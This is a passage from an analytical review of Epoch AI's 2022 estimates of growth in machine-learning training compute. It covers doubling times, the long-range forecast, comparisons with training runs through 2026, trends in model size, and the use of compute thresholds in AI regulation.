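The doubling times don't fit a single slowing trend well, because compute that doubled every 3.7 months and then every 4.5 can't have doubled only every 5.7 months overall unless it dropped in between. The fitted lines do drop, from about 10^21 FLOP at the end of 2017 to 5 × 10^19 just afterwards, but it is hard to believe that the typical milestone model suddenly used a twentieth of the compute. The regular-scale lines also drop, by about fivefold. Fits to four or five years of such scattered data are probably too noisy to distinguish a doubling time of 3.7 months from one of 4.5.

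When the team instead split the data at the start of 2016, the line for regular-scale models began almost exactly where the earlier line ended, at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. This is the best support for their interpretation, although they had removed the models that used the most compute only from the later period, which lowers the later line.

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero account for much of the disagreement. As a reader of the comparison post pointed out, AlphaGo Master used 22 times as much compute as any earlier model when it appeared in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero used twice as much as that in October and held the record until August 2021. Both were near the end of OpenAI's chart, where they made growth look faster, and near the beginning of the period Lyzhov studied, where they made it look slower. One member of the team was sympathetic to the view that both are off the trend.

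An appendix to the compute paper supports this view. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a separate trend to models that had set a record for training compute. Excluding the two AlphaGo models, the doubling time was 7.2 months before 2016 and 7.5 months after. The estimates are rough because so few models set records, but they show no sign of a slowdown.

### Whether to double timelines

The team advised people who had relied on OpenAI's figure to roughly double their timelines. For compute alone, the factor is closer to 1.7. A 1,000-fold increase takes about ten doublings, which is 34 months at OpenAI's rate and 57 months at the new one.

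Doubling is more accurate for forecasts about cost. Lohn and Musser (2022) extrapolated training costs at OpenAI's rate in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and concluded that such growth could not last long. Costs grow more slowly than compute because chips get cheaper. If the price of computation halves every two years, the cost of a training run doubles every 4.0 months at OpenAI's rate and every 7.5 months at the new one, so it takes 1.9 times as long to reach a budget limit.

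Neither figure applies to forecasts of the largest models if one accepts the three eras. At the large-scale doubling time of 9.9 months, a 1,000-fold increase takes more than eight years, almost three times as long as at OpenAI's rate. The choice between one trend and two mattered more to such forecasts than the headline correction did. Growth at the frontier has since been closer to the regular-scale rate. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gave a doubling time of 5.2 months for leading language models.

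## How the estimates held up and who used them

### The forecast to 2080

The sequence's own forecast, *Projecting compute trends in Machine Learning*, builds on Cotra's 2020 report. Cotra tried to work out when developers could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six "biological anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, to estimate how much compute such a model would need. She then forecast how much compute developers would have each year, based on the price of computation, their spending and algorithmic progress.

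Epoch AI's founders kept the anchors but replaced the supply forecast with their own trend in training compute. That trend already reflects cheaper chips and bigger budgets, so they did not have to forecast either one. They left out algorithmic progress. Including it would have made the dates earlier.

Budgets can't outgrow the economy forever, so the team had to assume when fast growth would end. They repeated a 2018 analysis by Carey with their new doubling time of about six months, and weighted three scenarios by best guess:

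| Price of computation falls tenfold every | Fast growth lasts another | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 8 years | 75% |
| 7 years | 12 years | 20% |
| 4 years | 18 years | 5% |

In each of 10,000 simulated paths, growth slides from the fast rate back to a doubling time of about 20 months. The growth rate in year t is a weighted geometric mean of the two rates, and the weight on the fast one is

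w(t) = exp(−(t − 2022)² / 2(R − 2022)²)

where R is the "reversion date". The post puts this weight at one half when t = R, but the formula gives about 0.61, so fast growth lingers a little longer than the text suggests.

The median path reaches 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025, 5 × 10^28 in 2030 and 3 × 10^32 in 2040. It passes the lowest anchor in August 2030, the median anchor of about 2 × 10^34 FLOP in August 2046 and the highest in May 2072. The 95% interval for passing the median anchor runs from 2039 to 2060.

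The later dates look somewhat early. The median doubles every 13 months from 2040 to 2080 (0.27 orders of magnitude a year), although most paths should have slowed to a doubling time of about 20 months by then. With a 20-month doubling time from 2040 on, the date for the median anchor would be about four years later. The team called its results projections rather than predictions, and expected doubling to take longer than 20 months after the reversion if Moore's law broke down.

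A reader asked for the same chart in dollars. A team member replied that they had not separated cheaper computation from higher spending, and pointed to Lohn and Musser's report for a rough upper bound.

The cost of the training run projected for 2030 can be roughly estimated from GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020. If the price of computation falls tenfold every 7 years, the 2030 run would cost about $25 billion. It would cost $2 billion if the tenfold fall takes 4 years, and $100 billion if it takes 12.

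The price of computation has so far fallen faster than in the scenario given three quarters of the weight. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million. Comparing this with GPT-3 implies that the price of computation fell tenfold about every four years. Both training costs are rough, but Epoch AI's estimate that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023 also implies a tenfold fall in under six years.

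Another reader asked why the forecast used six months when the team had just reported about ten for the largest models.

### Training compute since 2022

The compute paper's trend line for large-scale models ended at about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in February 2022. The table extends that line using doubling times of 9.9 months (the large-scale trend), 5.7 months (the regular-scale trend) and 3.4 months (OpenAI's), and lists the largest training run known at each date.

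| Date | 9.9 months | 5.7 months | 3.4 months | Largest known run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^25 | GPT-4, 2 × 10^25 |
| December 2023 | 4 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 | Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10^25 |
| February 2025 | 1 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^27 | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 |
| October 2026 | 4 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^28 | GPT-6 Astra, almost 10^27 |

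The first three estimates are Epoch's. The last is from a New York Times article, and its date is the article's. Parekh repeated the figure in his newsletter (*AI*, 2026).

The 9.9-month doubling rate was much too slow to match the records. Even OpenAI's rate looked too slow in March 2023, but by late 2026 its projection was more than 70 times too high. Records also shouldn't be compared with a line through the middle of a group, because they will usually lie above the line.

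On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, Grok-3 used three times as much compute as the next largest, Claude Opus 4, whose estimate is speculative. Of the 25 models on the list with numerical estimates, 22 used between 1 and 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4.5 came out in the same month as Grok-3 and used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly what a 5.7-month doubling time would predict, though this is partly luck.

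The sequence's projection for the largest model of 2025 had an upper limit of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok-3 used more than three times that. By October 2026 the median path would reach roughly 8 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra.

A trend fitted to many models tests the earlier estimate better than any single model does. Epoch AI's 2024 update used 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, up from 98 in the 2022 paper. It found that training compute had grown 4.1-fold a year (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6), compared with 4.4-fold in the 2022 paper. Models released after February 2022 give 4.4-fold on their own, but their interval of 1.5 to 11.8 is too wide to test the old trend well. Epoch recommended summarizing recent growth as 4 to 5 times a year, a doubling time of 5.2 to 6 months.

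The slow trend for large-scale models did not hold up in later data. When Epoch applied its old selection rule to the new data, it found 3.7-fold growth a year, compared with 2.3-fold in the 2022 paper. Part of the difference comes from the period, since the new figure starts in 2010 and the old one in 2016. But the ten largest models at any given time, Epoch's new definition of the frontier, had also grown 4.2-fold a year since about 2018.

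Those frontier models had grown faster before 2018, so there was a real slowdown. Epoch tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so they could grow quickly until runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP required large dedicated clusters. The 2024 estimate excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go programs from 2017. Including them lowers recent growth to 3.3-fold.

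Epoch also checked its rates by starting from GPT-3 in 2020 and assuming training compute grew 4-fold or 5-fold a year. This gives 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out with an estimated 2 × 10^25. Epoch had fitted those rates to data that included GPT-4, so the match is not an independent test. With only earlier data, Epoch would have had to choose between 3.2-fold growth for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Those two rates give estimates for Gemini Ultra of 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

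### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

In November 2026, Epoch gave a doubling time of 5.2 months, or fivefold growth a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Most of the evidence is older than that date suggests. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes in a footnote that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Growth from the 2022 starting point to 10^26 FLOP by December 2026 implies a doubling time of 8.3 months, which is closer to the rejected large-scale rate than to 5.7 months.

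But "most" leaves room for exceptions, and another LessWrong user, replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecaster's analysis of Mythos, gives only one figure, a colleague's speculation of about 10^27 FLOP, which would be on Epoch's trend. McCandlish also said that outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute, which casts some doubt on Epoch's speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025.

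The fivefold trend describes the largest training runs, which often don't produce the best models. In September 2025, Epoch AI noted that most leading models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. It expected growth to resume with GPT-6. If the New York Times figure is right, GPT-6 Astra used about 15 times as much compute as GPT-4.5.

Growth in computing capacity is distinct from growth in training runs. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025.

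Capacity limits how long training runs can keep growing. If OpenAI and Anthropic together use a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple their use every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the total, and fourfold growth would require investment in chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. On these assumptions fast growth ends around 2030, the most likely reversion date in the 2022 forecast.

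### Model size

The parameter trends held up much worse. If parameter counts had doubled every 8 months from GPT-3's 175 billion in 2020, a model in 2024 would have had 11 trillion parameters. Doubling every 4 months would have led to 700 trillion. Meta's Llama 3.1, among the largest models of 2024 with a published size, has 405 billion. Some undisclosed models are probably larger, but training a dense model with 700 trillion parameters would take about 10^27 FLOP, more than any run known at the time, even with only the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3.

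Both rates come from the July 2022 paper on model size. Villalobos and colleagues favoured two explanations for the "parameter gap" between 20 and 70 billion parameters. The first is that models beyond about 20 billion parameters require different methods of splitting the work across chips, so a mid-sized model may offer poor value. The second is that GPT-3 opened the gap because it was ten times larger than earlier models. Developers who wanted to beat it then had to build a model as large, while others kept theirs much smaller.

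In hindsight, the flat trend above the gap was the most useful result in that paper. Extrapolating it would have come much closer to Llama 3.1 than extrapolating either headline rate.

In March 2022, DeepMind researchers reported that developers should increase parameters and training data in equal proportion, which was a reason to enlarge models more slowly. Earlier scaling laws had implied that parameters should grow faster than data. The researchers' model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed DeepMind's Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used about the same compute but trained on far less text.

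Under this advice, model size grows only with the square root of compute, so if compute doubles every 5.7 months, parameters double every 11.4 months. Developers increased parameters even more slowly. Llama 3.1 used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 120 times as much as GPT-3, with only 2.3 times the parameters. At six FLOP per parameter per token, this works out to nearly 16 trillion training tokens, about 50 times GPT-3's data.

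Developers also disclosed less, and by 2024 the leading companies rarely gave out even parameter counts. Sevilla told Filan in episode 37 of the podcast AXRP that he was sad about this, though he understood that the information helps competitors. Of the 33 models on Epoch's mid-2025 list, nine have high-precision compute estimates and eight have no estimate.

For some of the remaining models, Epoch inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tried the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of 4.6 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2. This is accurate enough for a chart that spans many orders of magnitude, but not for deciding whether a model is above a legal threshold.

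### Whether training compute still measures enough

Training compute is a weaker guide to what a model can do than it was in 2022, mainly because of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Until about September 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute to learn from text than in all later stages of training combined. Developers then found that they could gain as much by tripling the compute for the later stages as by tripling the compute for learning from text. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

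A training compute total can include reinforcement learning, as McCandlish's figures for Claude do. But equal totals no longer suggest similar abilities, and the total is harder to estimate from hardware because much of reinforcement learning consists of running the model to produce attempts, which uses chips inefficiently. Epoch's figures for Grok 4 illustrate the uncertainty. Epoch estimates about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and 246 million hours on H100 chips, which implies 57% of the chips' 16-bit peak. That is above Epoch's usual range of 30% to 50%, though the true utilization would be lower if some of the work used faster 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch calls xAI's statements about the run vague.

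The AlphaGo models were an early case of the same problem. In 2024, Epoch left them out of its preferred trend because they had learned through intensive reinforcement learning and used most of their compute to generate data. That reason for treating a system as an exception gets weaker with each new generation of reasoning models.

The estimates leave out the compute used to run a model. This mattered little when every answer took about the same amount of compute, but reasoning models can do better on hard problems by running longer. Epoch's combined index of benchmark results has risen by 14 points a year since these models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models that don't reason. The training compute data show no matching acceleration.

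The final training run is also a small part of what OpenAI and other developers spend on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before going public. Running models for customers took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

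These demands can hold back training runs. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a GPT-5 that continued OpenAI's pattern of 100-fold increases would have occupied about half of the company's chips for three months. Epoch's Josh You thought that would have been "pretty irresponsible".

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish a different measure, the error a model makes when predicting text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November 2026 that laboratories use it to set common limits on progress. Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 scaling laws had helped motivate Epoch's work and who is now at Anthropic, published its figures in reply. But Kaplan (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this error doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. It therefore doesn't capture the stage that has made compute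 totals hard to interpret.

### Who used the work

The compute paper appeared at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks in 2022. The software news site InfoQ reported the paper's three eras and their doubling times, and pointed readers to an animated version of the data on Our World in Data. InfoQ also quoted Heim's reply to a request for the same figures for running models. He said companies shared those even less often than training compute.

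Later work has mostly used the database that grew out of the paper. By November 2026 Epoch AI had expanded it from 123 models to over 3,700. Space War reported in *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) that Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, gives a doubling time of about five months for training compute. Epoch lists the AI Index and the British government among those that cite its research.

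Forecasters use the later figures too. In February 2026, the blog Astral Codex Ten compared Cotra's old assumptions with Epoch's newer estimates. An extract in the wiki entry *AlexNet* treats the newer estimates as close to the "real" answer. Four years earlier, Cotra's work had supplied half of the sequence's forecast.

Compute also became a legal criterion. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26. The 2022 paper measured growth and proposed no such limits, so it probably isn't the source of either number. Epoch's later lists are more clearly connected to these laws because they show how many models a threshold covers. GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, in 2023, and Epoch had counted 33 by mid-2025.

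A fixed compute threshold covers more models as training runs grow, but it can miss capable models that need less compute. McCandlish made the second point when he disclosed Anthropic's figures. Anthropic had supported SB 53 with 10^26 FLOP as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thought Anthropic trained more efficiently. He also wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how quickly AI is accelerating research.

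On LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters. If a leading model needs less than 10^26 FLOP, a cluster too small to attract attention could train one sooner than the proposals assume. The user who had pointed out the possible exceptions replied that this depends on how much compute dangerous capabilities need, and guessed that matching Anthropic's first Fable model would still take about 10^26 FLOP even with the latest training methods.
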